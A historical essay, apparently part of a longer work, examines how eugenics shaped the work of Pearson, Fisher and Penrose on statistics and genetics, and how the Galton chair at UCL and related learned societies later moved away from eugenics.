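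Teachers graded the children's intelligence on a scale designed by Pearson, which he asserted measured "innate mental power" and not acquired knowledge. He and Moul then compared the grades with the parents' literacy. When the full tables showed no significant relation, they merged the categories into two-by-two tables and calculated tetrachoric correlations. Among boys with two literate parents, 57 per cent were graded "intelligent" or better, against 48 per cent of the other boys. The figures for girls were 36 and 30 per cent. Delzell and Poliak found that chance alone would produce a gap as large as the boys' about 3 times in 100, and one as large as the girls' about 21 times in 100. They could reproduce Pearson and Moul's correlation for the boys but not the one for the girls, which they suspect is a mistake. Pearson and Moul nevertheless treated the boys' result as confirmation of the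 girls'.

Their response to this result is better evidence of bias than the arithmetic. They accepted that the relation was slight and inferred that illiterate parents lacked schooling more than intelligence. That removed one reason for keeping such families out, but they still recommended exclusion and immediately offered another reason, asking whether an illiterate man could make a good citizen.

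Delzell and Poliak judge the study partly by professional guidelines from 1999, and two American reviewers at the time, S. J. Holmes and E. A. Hooton, praised Pearson for bringing statistical rigour to the subject. But Pearson could have seen what was wrong with his comparison groups without later standards. In the typhoid report of 1904, he worried that the soldiers who volunteered for inoculation might be "more cautious and careful" than the rest, and so less likely to fall ill anyway. He proposed registering all the volunteers and inoculating every second one, so that the two groups would be alike. He took no such care when he compared the children of Jewish immigrants with Gentile children whom other people had measured in other years.

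## Did eugenics shape Fisher's statistics and genetics?

Pearson spent years collecting correlations between relatives but did not think Mendel's laws could account for them. Mendelian factors produced distinct types, such as round or wrinkled peas, whereas human height varies continuously. Fisher's *The Correlation between Relatives on the Supposition of Mendelian Inheritance* (1918) showed that Mendel's laws would produce much the same correlations if many factors affected height. Geneticists still build on the paper. The historian Bernard Norton thought it also served eugenics, because it attributed almost none of the variation to the environment.

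### From separate genes to a smooth curve

People carry two copies of each gene, one from each parent. Suppose a gene has a tall version and a short version, equally common, and each tall copy adds a centimetre. If only that gene affected height, there would be three heights: a quarter of people would have no tall copy, half would have one and a quarter would have two. With ten such genes, a person can have anything from 0 to 20 tall copies. About 18 per cent of people would have exactly ten, and only one in a million would have all twenty. The 21 possible heights form a rough bell curve, and differences in diet and illness blur the steps between them.

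Charlesworth and Edwards (2018), in *A century of variance*, note that Mendel had suggested this explanation himself and that two plant geneticists, Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States, had tested it by 1910. Fisher then worked out what it implied for relatives in a population whose members choose their own partners.

Fisher needed a measure of variation that he could divide among causes. Standard deviations don't add up. Two independent causes that would separately produce standard deviations in height of 3 and 4 centimetres together produce one of 5, not 7. Their squares do add up (9 + 16 = 25), and Fisher named the square of the standard deviation the variance. Here one cause accounts for 9/25 of the variance, or 36 per cent, and the other for 64 per cent. He warned against "loose phrases about the 'percentage of causation'", since these figures describe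 differences within a population and not how any one person came to be tall.

### The share left to the environment

Fisher split the genetic variance into two parts. The additive part comes from the effect of each copy of a gene on its own. The rest comes from dominance, which occurs when someone with one copy of each version does not fall halfway between people with two copies of either. A parent passes on only one copy of each gene, so a child cannot inherit the effect of a parent's pair. Two siblings, however, receive the same pair from their parents one time in four, so dominance makes siblings more alike than parent and child.

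Fisher applied this to height. If heredity were wholly additive, the environment had no effect and people married at random, the correlation between parent and child would be 0.5. But tall people tend to marry tall people. The correlation between husbands and wives was 0.28, which raises the expected correlation between parent and child to 0.64. The observed correlation was 0.51, so the additive part of heredity accounts for about 79 per cent of the variance, and something else must explain the other 21 per cent.

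The rest of the variance could come from dominance or the environment, and Fisher used the correlation between siblings to decide which. By his equations, the additive part alone would give brothers a correlation of about 0.48, but the observed figure was 0.54. Siblings share only a quarter of the variance due to dominance, so multiplying the gap of 0.06 by four gives dominance's share, 24 per cent. The additive and dominance parts then add up to slightly more than 100 per cent, leaving nothing for the environment. According to *Genotype by environment interaction and breeding for robustness in livestock*, a review of animal breeding, Fisher thought at the time that the environment's share was probably below 5 per cent.

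The weak point is Fisher's inference of dominance from the gap between 0.48 and 0.54. His equations treat the environment as "arbitrary outside causes" that affect each person separately, like errors of measurement. But brothers eat the same food and catch the same illnesses. If their shared home produced the gap, there may be no dominance, and the missing 21 per cent is due to the environment. Later research supports this reading. Charlesworth and Edwards report that shared surroundings probably explain most of the extra resemblance between siblings, and that genes account for about 80 per cent of the variance in height within a population.

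Norton, quoted by Aylward and colleagues, called the 1918 paper a "stunning contribution to eugenics". If the environment explained almost none of the differences between people, only changes in who had children, not social reform, could improve the population for long. Fisher drew this conclusion himself in 1919. Bodmer and colleagues reply that the paper does not mention eugenics and that Fisher wrote it to settle the quarrel between the biometricians and the Mendelians.

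That silence proves little, because Fisher had sketched the argument for a eugenics society in 1911. His contemporaries' work is better evidence for their side. Yule pointed out in 1906 that Pearson's objection to Mendelism depended on needlessly strict assumptions. In 1910 the German physician Wilhelm Weinberg published a detailed mathematical treatment that was similar in many ways to Fisher's, though Fisher did not know of it. Sewall Wright independently developed another. Mendelism and biometry would evidently have been reconciled without Fisher's eugenic hopes.

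Norton's case is stronger for the assumption about the environment. Fisher justified it by citing Galton and Pearson, who had found that "all measurable environment" had much less effect than heredity on traits such as stature. But Pearson used crude measures of environment, such as a father's wages. Fisher also cited Galton's evidence that identical twins differ very little, but twins usually grow up in the same home. Someone already convinced that heredity mattered most had little reason to look further. The assumption was also the simplest to work with, and anyone trained in the theory of errors might have made it. Hereditarian belief may have made Fisher too ready to accept the assumption, but variance can be divided up without it.

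Even if Fisher's percentages had been right, his conclusion about social reform would not have followed. The percentages were shares of variance, which reflect only the range of environments that people already live in. If every child in a country ate equally badly, diet would account for none of the differences in their height, yet better food could make them all taller. Haldane held, more generally, that nobody could know without investigation how people with different genetic make-ups would respond to new surroundings, which might even reverse the differences between them.

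### The arithmetic of sterilisation

In 1917 Reginald Punnett, the professor of genetics at Cambridge and a committed eugenist, calculated how long it would take to rid a population of "feeble-mindedness". Like most geneticists of the time, he assumed that a single recessive gene caused it. Such a gene affects only people who have two copies, but carriers, who have one copy, can pass it on.

Let q be the proportion of copies of the gene that are recessive. If people choose partners at random with respect to the gene, a proportion q² of the population will be affected and 2q(1 − q) will be carriers. Punnett took the frequency of feeble-mindedness in the United States to be 3 per 1,000, which makes q the square root of 0.003, or about 0.055. More than 10 per cent of the population would then be carriers, about 35 for every affected person. Only one in eighteen recessive copies would be in an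 affected person, whom a doctor could identify.

Now suppose that no affected person has children. The next generation's parents are all non-carriers, a proportion (1 − q)² of the original population, or carriers. Half of the carriers' copies are recessive, so the gene's new frequency is

q₁ = q(1 − q) / [(1 − q)² + 2q(1 − q)] = q/(1 + q)

Repeating the step n times gives

qₙ = q/(1 + nq)

After one generation, q falls from 0.0548 to 0.0519, and the number of people affected falls by about a tenth, from 3 to 2.7 per 1,000. Reducing that number to 1 in 100,000 requires q to fall to 0.00316, which takes 1/0.00316 − 1/0.0548 = 316 − 18 = 298 generations. Punnett, who had consulted the mathematician G. H. Hardy, estimated "something over 250 generations", or about 8,000 years. Progress slows because carriers hold a larger share of the gene's copies as it becomes rarer.

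Punnett did not want eugenists to give up. He hoped that they could learn to identify carriers and restrict their reproduction too. But opponents of sterilisation seized on his figures, and in 1924 Fisher published a reply in the *Eugenics Review*. His best-known numbers come from the same formula, with a starting frequency of 1 in 100 that Punnett had also used:

| Affected at the start | Fall after one generation | Fall after three generations | Generations to reach 1 in 100,000 |
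|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 17.4% | 40.8% | 306 |
| 3 in 1,000 | 10.1% | 26.2% | 298 |

Aylward and McGuire (2025), in *Defective data*, point out that Fisher's 17.4 per cent and his "more than forty per cent" only restated Punnett's results. Punnett counted the generations needed to make the condition very rare, whereas Fisher counted the cases a policy would prevent at once. Both calculations were correct. For a frequency of 3 per 1,000, Fisher gave a fall of "over 11%", slightly more than the formula yields, but his supporters preferred to quote the larger figure.

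Fisher then made a separate argument that did change Punnett's assumptions. He wrote that the feeble-minded "undoubtedly gravitate to the lowest social stratum" and often had children with one another. If both parents have two copies of a recessive gene, all their children will be affected, so preventing such births removes more cases than it would if people mated at random. He also thought that several genes were probably involved. He relied on Goddard's flawed family data to estimate how concentrated the condition was. *The Duty of Medicine to the Race* (1929), a presidential address to a medical society in Bristol, credited Fisher with predicting a fall of one-third in the first generation.

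Doctors could check these predictions against their patients' families. On Punnett's assumptions, about 11 per cent of affected people should have at least one affected parent if the condition occurs in 3 people per 1,000, and 19 per cent if it occurs in 1 in 100. Marriages between affected people would raise the figure. Alfred Tredgold, a psychiatrist, estimated from years of experience that only about 5 per cent of people certified as mentally deficient had a parent who was also certified. He thought Fisher's 17 per cent, which was calculated for a hypothetical population, an "absurdity". Although Tredgold's own figure was probably too low, because it left out affected parents who had never been certified, it came from real families.

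The Eugenics Society, then campaigning for a sterilisation bill, valued Fisher's estimate partly because it sounded authoritative. Its president, Bernard Mallet, asked him for a longer pamphlet, "something technical and rather difficult to understand", to show doctors that genetics was more complicated than they assumed. In July 1930 Mallet called the estimate one of the Society's chief weapons, but by the end of the year the Society had dropped it from its pamphlet. Its general secretary, Carlos Blacker, complained that Fisher now described the estimate as an academic calculation, meant only to correct a misleading use of Punnett's results. Fisher's eugenics clearly influenced which question he asked and how he presented the answer, but both sides of the sterilisation debate used the formula.

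### Why civilisations fall

*The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) is one of the founding works of modern evolutionary biology. In its first seven chapters, Fisher combined natural selection with Mendelian genetics and explained, among other things, why most species produce about equal numbers of males and females. In the last five, he tried to explain why civilisations decline.

Fisher's explanation for the decline of civilizations grew out of a remark by Galton about the English peerage. Galton had noticed that noble families often died out after the heirs married heiresses. A woman usually inherited a fortune because she had no brothers, so he thought she probably came from infertile stock. Aylward's *R. A. Fisher, eugenics, and the campaign for family allowances* describes how Fisher extended this idea to whole societies. Fisher assumed that fertility was partly inherited,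 including the temperament that leads people to marry early or late. He also assumed that talent was inherited and helped people rise in society. Children from small families had an advantage too, because they shared their parents' money with fewer siblings. A couple with £6,000 could leave £3,000 to each of two children, but only £1,000 to each of six. Talented people and people from infertile families would therefore both rise and marry each other. Over generations, the upper classes would combine high ability with low fertility, and the ability would gradually disappear from the population. Fisher thought that this had ruined Rome and Babylon and now threatened Britain.

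In the preface to *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection*, Fisher insisted that his conclusions about humans were "strictly inseparable from the more general chapters". His admirers have often treated the human chapters as an afterthought, encouraged by his daughter's account that he dictated the whole book in nine months, beginning in October 1928. *A Backwards Book*, published by Oxford's Faculty of History, describes a typescript of about seventy pages, dated August 1919, that Aylward found among Fisher's papers in Adelaide. It sets out the theory of decline, and long passages from it reappear word for word in the book Fisher later dictated.

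The typescript shows that the human chapters were not an afterthought. It is weaker evidence that the theory of decline shaped the biology, because Fisher had already published his major genetics paper in 1918. Fisher also told Haldane in 1930 that the biological chapters were "the scientific foundations of the rest", so the theory of decline depends on the genetics, not the other way round. Biologists have used the first seven chapters for decades without accepting the last five. This objection doesn't apply to Norton and MacKenzie's narrower claim about the book's emphasis on fitness, because that claim is about Fisher's choice of problems.

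Fisher found his remedy in *The Disinherited Family* (1924) by Eleanor Rathbone, a campaigner for women's rights. She wanted mothers to receive an allowance for each child, to relieve poverty and give women money of their own. Fisher had no sympathy with her feminism, but he saw that allowances could remove the financial advantage of having few children. He insisted they be proportional to the parents' earnings. A flat payment would cover much of what a labourer spent on a child but little of what a barrister spent, so it would not encourage barristers to have larger families.

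Few people agreed with him. Rathbone's society wanted a more equal distribution of wealth, and many eugenists feared overpopulation. Julian Huxley praised the scheme in print in 1931, and his brother Aldous, the novelist, recommended it to newspaper readers. But in 1934 the Eugenics Society refused to publish the pamphlet that Fisher's committee had spent nearly two years preparing.

Haldane accepted much of Fisher's analysis for the sake of argument but drew the opposite political conclusion. If inherited wealth rewarded infertility, he wrote, a socialist state without inheritance would probably be "more eugenic than our present society". By 1936 Julian Huxley had also come to think that eugenists should change the social system. Fisher's preference for allowances over socialism therefore came from his conservatism rather than his genetics.

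Fisher knew that his theory relied on poor evidence about class and fertility, and he campaigned for better questions in the 1931 census. Later analyses by Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Walter Bodmer did not support a simple inverse relation between IQ and fertility, or the decline in IQ that Fisher's argument implied. Bodmer and colleagues add that Fisher ignored how much schooling and parental wealth determined who rose socially. These findings cannot show whether the process occurred in Babylon, where nobody measured ability or counted children by class, but they remove the main reason for thinking that it was occurring in Britain.

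### Farm trials and significance tests

Aubrey Clayton makes a more sweeping charge against Fisher's statistics, writing in Nautilus that significance testing was "crafted and refined over the years specifically to articulate evolutionary and eugenicist arguments". Some of the early history supports him. One of Pearson's first examples was a set of skulls from early medieval graves in southern Germany, and he took the lopsided distribution of their measurements as a sign that two races were present.

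Fisher made most of his contributions, however, while trying to answer questions about crops. When he arrived at Rothamsted in 1919, the station had 66 years of records from field trials. Soil varies across a field, so it is hard to tell from such trials whether a plot yielded more wheat because of its fertiliser or its location.

Fisher's solution combined blocking and randomisation. Blocking means comparing treatments only within small areas where the soil is much the same. The experimenter might, for instance, mark out five pairs of neighbouring plots and fertilise one plot in each pair. Randomisation means choosing that plot by chance, such as by tossing a coin, so that neither the experimenter's preferences nor any hidden pattern in the soil can favour the fertiliser. If the fertiliser has no effect, the treated plot in each pair has an even chance of producing the higher yield. The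 chance of this happening in all five pairs is ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½, or 1 in 32, about 3 per cent. Researchers usually call a result significant if the chance is below 5 per cent, so higher yields from all five treated plots would count as evidence that the fertiliser works. The analysis of variance extends this method to many treatments at once and excludes the variation between blocks from the comparison.

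In this example the probability comes from the coin, so it requires no assumption about bell curves, populations or races. The method is of little help with the question that mattered most to eugenists, because no one can randomly assign children to parents. Applied consistently, Fisher's standards would have counted against much eugenic research, and he sometimes applied them himself. When E. J. Lidbetter traced the pedigrees of paupers in East London for the Eugenics Society, Fisher objected that the study had no control group and no data that could separate heredity from environment as causes of poverty. He was less demanding with Goddard's pedigrees, which supported a policy he wanted.

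The t-test, another of the standard significance tests, came from brewing. William Sealy Gosset, who worked for Guinness in Dublin, published it in 1908 under the name "Student". It indicates whether the average of a few measurements differs from an expected value by more than chance would readily produce. Brewers needed it because they often had only a handful of samples of barley or hops. Gosset had studied in Pearson's laboratory and published in Pearson's journal, but brewers would have had this problem even if the biometricians had never heard of eugenics. Fisher later extended Gosset's solution.

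The analysis of variance has more mixed origins. The idea of dividing variance among causes came partly from Fisher's interest in human inheritance, but he turned it into a general tool through farm experiments. The phrase "analysis of variance" already appears in the contents list of the 1918 paper, as the heading of a section on human heredity. Fisher published his first table of the modern kind in 1923, in a study of potatoes, and by then he had begun to treat the environment as something to measure or control.

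Eugenists' own writing does not fit Clayton's suggestion that they only needed to show that differences existed. Galton said that eugenics tried to determine "'how much' or 'how little' in precise and trustworthy figures". Fisher's 1918 paper is about how much heredity contributes, and his 1924 article is about how fast selection works. To judge whether selective breeding was worth the trouble, they needed to know more than that a difference existed.

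Clayton's complaint about authority is harder to dismiss. In 1932 Fisher wrote that "conclusions can be drawn from data alone", and Mallet's request for a difficult pamphlet shows how a campaign could exploit a reputation for objectivity. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, takes a middle position in *RA Fisher and the science of hatred* (2020). He thinks Fisher's methods "hold up just fine" without his racism, but that statisticians were wrong to overlook how central racism was to their field's history. He connects this racism with the habit of mistaking what researchers can measure for what they want to know. Fisher did something similar when he took social class as a sign of inherited ability, and randomisation cannot correct a poor choice of measure.

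### Penrose's case against eugenics

In 1931 Lionel Penrose, who came to genetics from psychiatry, began work at an institution for people with intellectual disabilities in Colchester, where he examined 1,280 patients and investigated their families. His 1938 report showed that their disabilities had many different causes, some genetic, some environmental and many mixed. This undermined the calculations about sterilisation more thoroughly than any dispute about mating, because they tracked the frequency of a single gene and "mental defect" was not a single condition.

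Penrose also used Fisher's division of variance to re-examine the inheritance of intelligence. Correlations between parents and children, and between siblings, were close to 0.5, which hereditarians regarded as strong evidence for heredity. Penrose replied that these values were "nowhere near what would be expected" if many additive genes were responsible. Additive heredity gives a correlation of exactly 0.5 when people marry at random, but people tend to marry others of similar intelligence, which on Fisher's theory should raise it. If husbands and wives had a correlation of 0.5, for example, purely additive heredity would give about 0.75 between parent and child. The observed correlations were well below that, so other causes could also be important.

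Fisher had explained a similar shortfall in height by dominance. Penrose accepted that dominance might explain part of it, but most geneticists thought the common genes behind ordinary differences in intelligence were additive. Penrose also allowed for the effect of a shared home, which Fisher's 1918 equations had left out.

Penrose's work on phenylketonuria showed that even a simple Mendelian condition need not have a fixed outcome. People with two copies of the recessive gene cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein, and its build-up damages the brain. Penrose recognised that heredity and environment interact in the condition, and doctors later found that a special diet begun in infancy prevents most of the disability.

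Selection can still change a population. Since 1896 researchers in Illinois have bred maize for high oil content, and Charlesworth and Edwards show that the average eventually rose by more than twenty times the original standard deviation. Penrose claimed only that better living conditions could easily outweigh the effect of differing birth rates. He was a Quaker and a man of the left, and his convictions may have made him more inclined than Fisher to look for environmental causes. But he published the correlations and the reasoning, so a hereditarian could check them.

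Penrose also challenged the eugenists' idea of merit. In a paper he read to the Eugenics Society in 1949, he pointed out that biologists define fitness as the ability to survive and reproduce. By that definition, the poor families whose birth rate alarmed his audience were the fittest people in Britain, and "the superiority of the infertile intellectuals is illusory", he wrote. Two years later Blacker wrote that his pronouncements were "just about our most serious problem".

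## How did eugenics enter university departments and learned societies, and how did it leave?

Penrose was a professor of eugenics when he made these remarks. He had held the Galton chair at UCL since 1945, and he disliked its title so much that he used notepaper headed simply "The Galton Laboratory". He spent eighteen years trying to change the title, which Galton had written into his will.

### Galton's offer to the university

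In October 1904 Galton offered the University of London, the federal university to which UCL belonged, £1,500 for three years' study of what he called national eugenics. He would consider a permanent endowment of about £500 a year if the results satisfied him. Pearson prints Galton's letter in *Life of Francis Galton*. Galton budgeted £200 to £250 a year for a research fellow and £80 to £100 for a clerk, and assumed that they could use "the stamped official writing paper of the University".

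A committee that included Galton and Pearson met four days later and, as Pearson remembered it, spent most of the meeting defining national eugenics. The committee defined it as the study of "the agencies under social control" that might improve or impair "the racial qualities of future generations". Galton then opened a Eugenics Record Office in Gower Street, near UCL. Its first fellow, Edgar Schuster, collected records of families with many distinguished members. Galton later said that his small endowment had won eugenics "the recognition of its importance by the University of London".

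Schuster resigned in October 1906. Galton was 84 and had been ill with bronchitis, so he asked whether Pearson could absorb the office into his Biometric Laboratory, which had its own money from the Drapers' Company, a London livery company. Pearson recalled that he had "stood as far as possible aloof" from the office because Galton wanted immediate results, while Pearson's own inquiries could take five or six years. Galton still had £1,000 to pay the university, and in a letter included in Pearson's biography he wondered whether to make the payment conditional on Pearson having complete control. Pearson agreed to do the work for a year or eighteen months. He began in February 1907, and the office became the Francis Galton Laboratory for National Eugenics.

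Magnello regards Pearson's takeover of the laboratory as a personal favour to Galton, but Pearson's own words make it unlikely that it was only that. A year later he did offer to make way for someone else, and he told Galton that if eugenics and even biometry closed down, he would turn to astronomy. His reluctance concerned time, methods and the risk of quarrelling with a friend. He described his difference with Galton as one between "our modes of approach to the same goal". In May 1909, after hearing that a rich American might help the laboratory, he confessed to "golden dreams of a Eugenics Institute, a hive of workers".

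### The chair of eugenics

In November 1906 Galton sent a confidential draft of the terms of his bequest to the university's senior officers, who approved it and suggested changes. His will of that year, which Pearson prints in *Eugenics as a Creed and the Last Decade of Galton's Life*, allowed two-thirds of the university's Senate to divert the money after ten years to biometry, statistics or sociology if they thought those subjects "more worthy of support".

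Galton's final will, dated October 1908, endowed "The Galton Professorship of Eugenics", with a laboratory and library. The UCL historian Joe Cain transcribes the relevant part in *Eugenics Money at UCL from Francis Galton*. The professor was to collect and discuss evidence, advise private people and public authorities about human inheritance, and "urge the conclusions as to social conduct which follow from such laws". Galton therefore expected the professor to campaign as well as do research. He hoped that the university would preserve the capital and house the laboratory near Pearson's, but stated that these hopes were not legally binding.

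In May 1909 Galton added a codicil to his will that allowed the university to leave the chair vacant for up to four years. Pearson had suggested this because neither of them could think of a suitable candidate. After showing Pearson the codicil, Galton inserted a wish that the university offer him the chair first and let him keep his Biometric Laboratory. Pearson learned of this only from the executors, after Galton died in January 1911. Galton had expected the endowment to exceed £50,000 and yield about £1,500 a year, though Magnello puts the sum at £30,000.

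The bequest allowed Pearson to give up the chair of applied mathematics, which he had held for 27 years, and with it his undergraduate teaching. UCL combined his two laboratories in a Department of Applied Statistics. Magnello quotes him as saying that he could now devote himself "solely" to "the advancement of the modern theory of statistics". Galton's money for eugenics therefore paid for a professor to work full-time on statistics, though it cannot explain correlation and chi-squared, which were already in use by then.

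Galton's money also paid for work on eugenics, as he had intended. Pearson's eugenics staff compiled pedigrees and, from 1925, had their own journal, the *Annals of Eugenics*, subtitled *A Journal for the Scientific Study of Racial Problems*. Pearson told the American biometrician Raymond Pearl that it would carry no papers developing statistical theory and would deal only with human beings, or with animal experiments that bore on them. Papers on theory continued to appear in *Biometrika*. Another donor, Sir Herbert Bartlett, paid for the building that housed both the biometric and eugenics laboratories. Pearson's plans put them at opposite ends of the second floor, but biometricians helped the eugenics staff with their calculations.

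When Pearson retired in 1933, twelve years before Penrose arrived, UCL separated statistics from eugenics. Pearson's son Egon took over statistics, while Fisher received the Galton chair and a new Department of Eugenics, where he was the only permanent academic. Cain explains in *What's Wrong With Fisher?* that most statisticians and biologists at the college wanted no involvement with eugenics. The university's managers knew Fisher's views when they appointed him, and they valued his advocacy as well as his mathematics. But his laboratory shrank, and during the Second World War the university moved him to Rothamsted against his wishes. He left for Cambridge in 1943.

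### What the Eugenics Education Society gained from Fisher

The Eugenics Education Society helped Fisher long before any university employed him. While working for an investment company in London, he spent much of his time at the Society's offices in Holborn. After war broke out, poor eyesight kept him out of the army and he left the city to teach. Leonard Darwin did not want to lose him, and found £100 a year in the Society's tight budget to pay for a quarter of his time, equivalent to a full-time salary of £400. Galton had budgeted no more than £250 a year for his full-time fellow in 1904, although wartime inflation makes the difference smaller in real terms.

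Aylward and colleagues quote the terms of Fisher's stipend, which required him to work on the Society's business "or, in default of that, on eugenic investigation", so he could do research when the Society had no other work for him. He catalogued new books in the library and reviewed dozens of works on genetics for the *Eugenics Review*. After Rothamsted hired him in 1919, he kept writing the reviews without pay, which suggests that his convictions did not depend on the stipend. The stipend had given Fisher, a schoolteacher with no laboratory or university library, the time and books to continue as a scientist.

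The Society needed someone who understood genetics, and its leaders wanted scientists to vouch for its proposals. By 1914 it had more than a thousand members, including many doctors, lawyers, teachers and clergy, but few could follow the new research. In 1910 its president, the barrister Montague Crackanthorpe, had urged the quarrelling biometricians and Mendelians to work together because eugenics required "the services of both". Fisher had mastered both approaches, and by the mid-1920s the Society could put a respected scientist's name to its figures on sterilisation.

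The Society was less willing to let Fisher direct its policy. In 1938 he complained that its directors were "almost impervious to scientific advice", and three years later he resigned from its council. He thought it had pushed geneticists aside and yielded too much to left-wing critics who emphasised the environment.

### Bateson's case for separation

William Bateson and Edith Rebecca Saunders founded the Genetical Society in June 1919. The Eugenics Education Society wanted friendly relations and invited Bateson to give its annual Galton Lecture. He eventually gave the lecture in 1921, but in it he explained why he had never joined the eugenics society.

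Bateson said that eugenists aimed at the betterment of the human race, while geneticists were investigating "a problem of pure physiology", and that they would "work most effectively without organic connexion". His underlying argument, which he had set out ten years earlier, was that researchers make the most progress when nobody requires them to show that their questions are useful. Specialists in what he considered applied subjects, including agriculture and eugenics, could then use their findings. If the two groups combined, he argued, the demand for practical results might determine what the researchers studied. He compared such alliances to those of spiders, "in which the fertilising partner is apt to be absorbed".

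This argument was meant to protect genetics, not to criticize eugenics. Bateson ended his own 1909 textbook with three pages on social applications, in which he expected communities "more fully emancipated from tradition" to apply genetics to their own populations. The two groups had no formal link, but they shared members. The Genetical Society's first president, the former prime minister Arthur Balfour, was an honorary member of the Eugenics Education Society and had welcomed delegates to its international congress in 1912. Punnett, who succeeded him in 1930, was also a member and had written in a textbook that education is to man "what manure is to the pea", meaning that it improves the individual but not his offspring.

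Bateson died in February 1926. The Eugenics Society, as it was now called, began drafting its sterilisation bill that year and looked for geneticists who would support it in public. In February 1927 it sent a circular letter to members of the Genetical Society. Fisher, Julian Huxley and three others who belonged to both societies signed it. They argued that politicians and doctors would never fully appreciate heredity unless the biologists who studied it lent their support. A month later the Eugenics Society elected four members of the Genetical Society, including its surviving co-founder, Saunders.

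The circular brought in only four recruits, and Parliament rejected the bill in 1931 by 167 votes to 89. But the eugenists faced no organised opposition from geneticists. In September 1930 the potato geneticist Redcliffe Salaman wrote to *The Times* that his colleagues had held "rather sternly aloof" from bodies such as the Eugenics Society and had left the practical applications to others. He now thought this unwise, writing that "retribution has overtaken us". According to Aylward and colleagues, he feared that while the Genetical Society kept silent, eugenists could speak as if the whole profession agreed with them.

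### The vote of 1934

The Genetical Society also had to decide whether to remain silent about Nazi claims. In autumn 1933 E. C. Richardson, a rabbit breeder and member, suggested that the Society oppose the "grossly unscientific attitude" to Jews. He understood that the committee preferred to wait until the Nazis had committed themselves further. On 22 May 1934 *The Times* quoted a Nazi official who defined a Jew as anyone with more than 10 per cent "Jewish blood". The next day Richardson wrote to Haldane, by then the Society's president, and proposed a letter to the newspaper. It would explain that inheritance by percentages of blood, which many people in Britain still believed in, had no scientific basis.

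Haldane publicly opposed the Nazis and supported Richardson privately, but he doubted whether such a letter was part of the Society's functions. He replied that "more harm would be done by splitting the society than good by protesting", and advised Richardson to propose a motion.

At the annual meeting on 30 June, Richardson proposed allowing the committee to express the Society's views on "any question relating to the scientific aspects of heredity raised in the press". Salaman, who was Jewish, seconded him. The motion lost by five votes to ten.

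The wording was broad and did not mention Germany, so a member could have voted against it only because he did not want a committee to speak for him. The result does not show that ten geneticists sympathised with Nazi racial theory. Haldane also had some reason to worry about a split, since the members included both committed eugenists and their critics. But Richardson had asked the Society to correct an elementary error about inheritance, which was well within its competence. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith had already written to *The Times* against Nazi race biology, probably on behalf of another learned society, the Royal Anthropological Institute. A letter from geneticists would probably not have changed German policy, but it could have corrected some British readers.

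Bateson's separation thus protected researchers from demands to be useful, but the habit of detachment also discouraged them from objecting when other people misused their subject, a drawback he had not discussed. Some geneticists did object. Lancelot Hogben at the London School of Economics attacked eugenics in print in 1931, and Haldane himself wrote popular essays against its class prejudices. But they spoke only for themselves, while the Eugenics Society could campaign as an organisation.

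### Penrose removes the word

Fisher's departure left the Department of Eugenics without a head. In 1944 the university merged it with Haldane's work to form a Department of Eugenics, Biometry and Genetics. According to Cain's *Lionel Penrose on Eugenics and anti-Eugenics at UCL*, Haldane had wanted a department to run, and the university wanted to keep Galton's money. The following year Penrose became Galton Professor. Haldane had favoured him, though Fisher disapproved.

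Haldane did not present the appointment as the end of eugenics. He wrote in *Nature* that with Penrose in the chair, the eugenic movement would become "a good deal more concrete". Penrose had other plans. In his inaugural lecture in 1946, he placed eugenics among "pernicious ideas based upon emotional bias". He then removed the word from one part of his work after another:

| | Old name | New name | Year |
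|---|---|---|---|
| Postgraduate course | Eugenics | Human Genetics | 1952 |
| Journal | *Annals of Eugenics* | *Annals of Human Genetics* | 1954 |
| Chair | Galton Professor of Eugenics | Galton Professor of Human Genetics | 1963 |
| Department | Eugenics, Biometry and Genetics | Human Genetics and Biometry | 1963 |

Penrose needed little help to rename the journal because he edited it. Under Fisher, the subtitle had already changed to refer to the "Genetic Study of Human Populations" instead of racial problems, and Penrose shortened it to *A Journal of Human Genetics* before changing the main title. In his editorial note, he said only that the new name reflected what the journal had been publishing in recent years. Haldane had "no possible objection" to the change.

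The chair was harder to rename because Galton had specified its title. The university's legal advice was that a new title would break its agreement with him and forfeit the gift. Officials also feared that future donors would hesitate if the university appeared to break its word. Cain takes this account from Harry Harris, who succeeded Penrose, and argues that the resistance was legal and not ideological. He is probably right about the officials' motives, but the university did eventually change the title, so the legal obstacle could be overcome. Galton's 1906 will contained a clause that would have let the Senate release the money for biometry, which includes the study of human inheritance, by a two-thirds vote at any time from 1916, but he later dropped it.

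Penrose's position improved in 1957, when Haldane left and Penrose became head of the department. Ifor Evans, UCL's provost, supported him, and the chair received its new title as the university prepared to choose Penrose's successor. Aylward and colleagues date the department's new name to 1963 as well, but Cain dates it to 1964.

Some later critics have treated the delay as a sign that eugenics continued under Penrose. In her 2020 report, the chair of UCL's inquiry into its history of eugenics cited his job title and outside donations, including $43,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation. In *Shirley Hodgson in Defence of Lionel Penrose*, Cain replies that the report omitted the inquiry committee's own 2019 conclusion that institutional support for eugenics ended under Penrose. The Rockefeller grant was for research in human genetics, and Penrose's publications and lectures from the 1940s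 onwards leave little doubt that he opposed eugenics. A title is also poor evidence of what a department does, since committed eugenists served as presidents of the Genetical Society, which never had "eugenics" in its name.

### Belief, money and the choice of professors

The chair existed because Galton believed in eugenics and lasted because of his money, but neither determined what its holders studied. Pearson, Fisher and Penrose all worked under the same clause of Galton's will. Pearson pursued statistical theory alongside eugenics, Fisher concentrated more on genetics, and Penrose argued that selective breeding was misguided. In a 1954 lecture at UCL, Penrose remarked that Fisher had more or less ignored the instruction to study national eugenics, which Penrose found encouraging.

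The professors' choices therefore mattered more to the research than Galton's conditions did, but outside events also influenced those choices. By 1945 the Nazis had discredited eugenics for many people, and biologists such as Hogben had spent years attacking its scientific claims, so another professor might also have moved towards medical genetics. But the change was not inevitable, because eugenics societies survived the war and sterilisation programmes continued in the United States and Canada. If the university had followed Fisher's preference instead of Haldane's, the eugenists might have kept their most respectable academic post in Britain for longer.

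New sources of money gave Penrose more independence. The Rockefeller grant ran for five years from January 1961 and was worth about £3,100 a year at the exchange rate of the time, roughly twice the annual income Galton had expected from his endowment in 1909. The university could also move away from eugenics without giving up Galton's money. In 2018 two funds with direct links to Galton still held more than £800,000, according to Students' Union UCL.

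## What did eugenics do to people, and to public trust in the sciences behind it?

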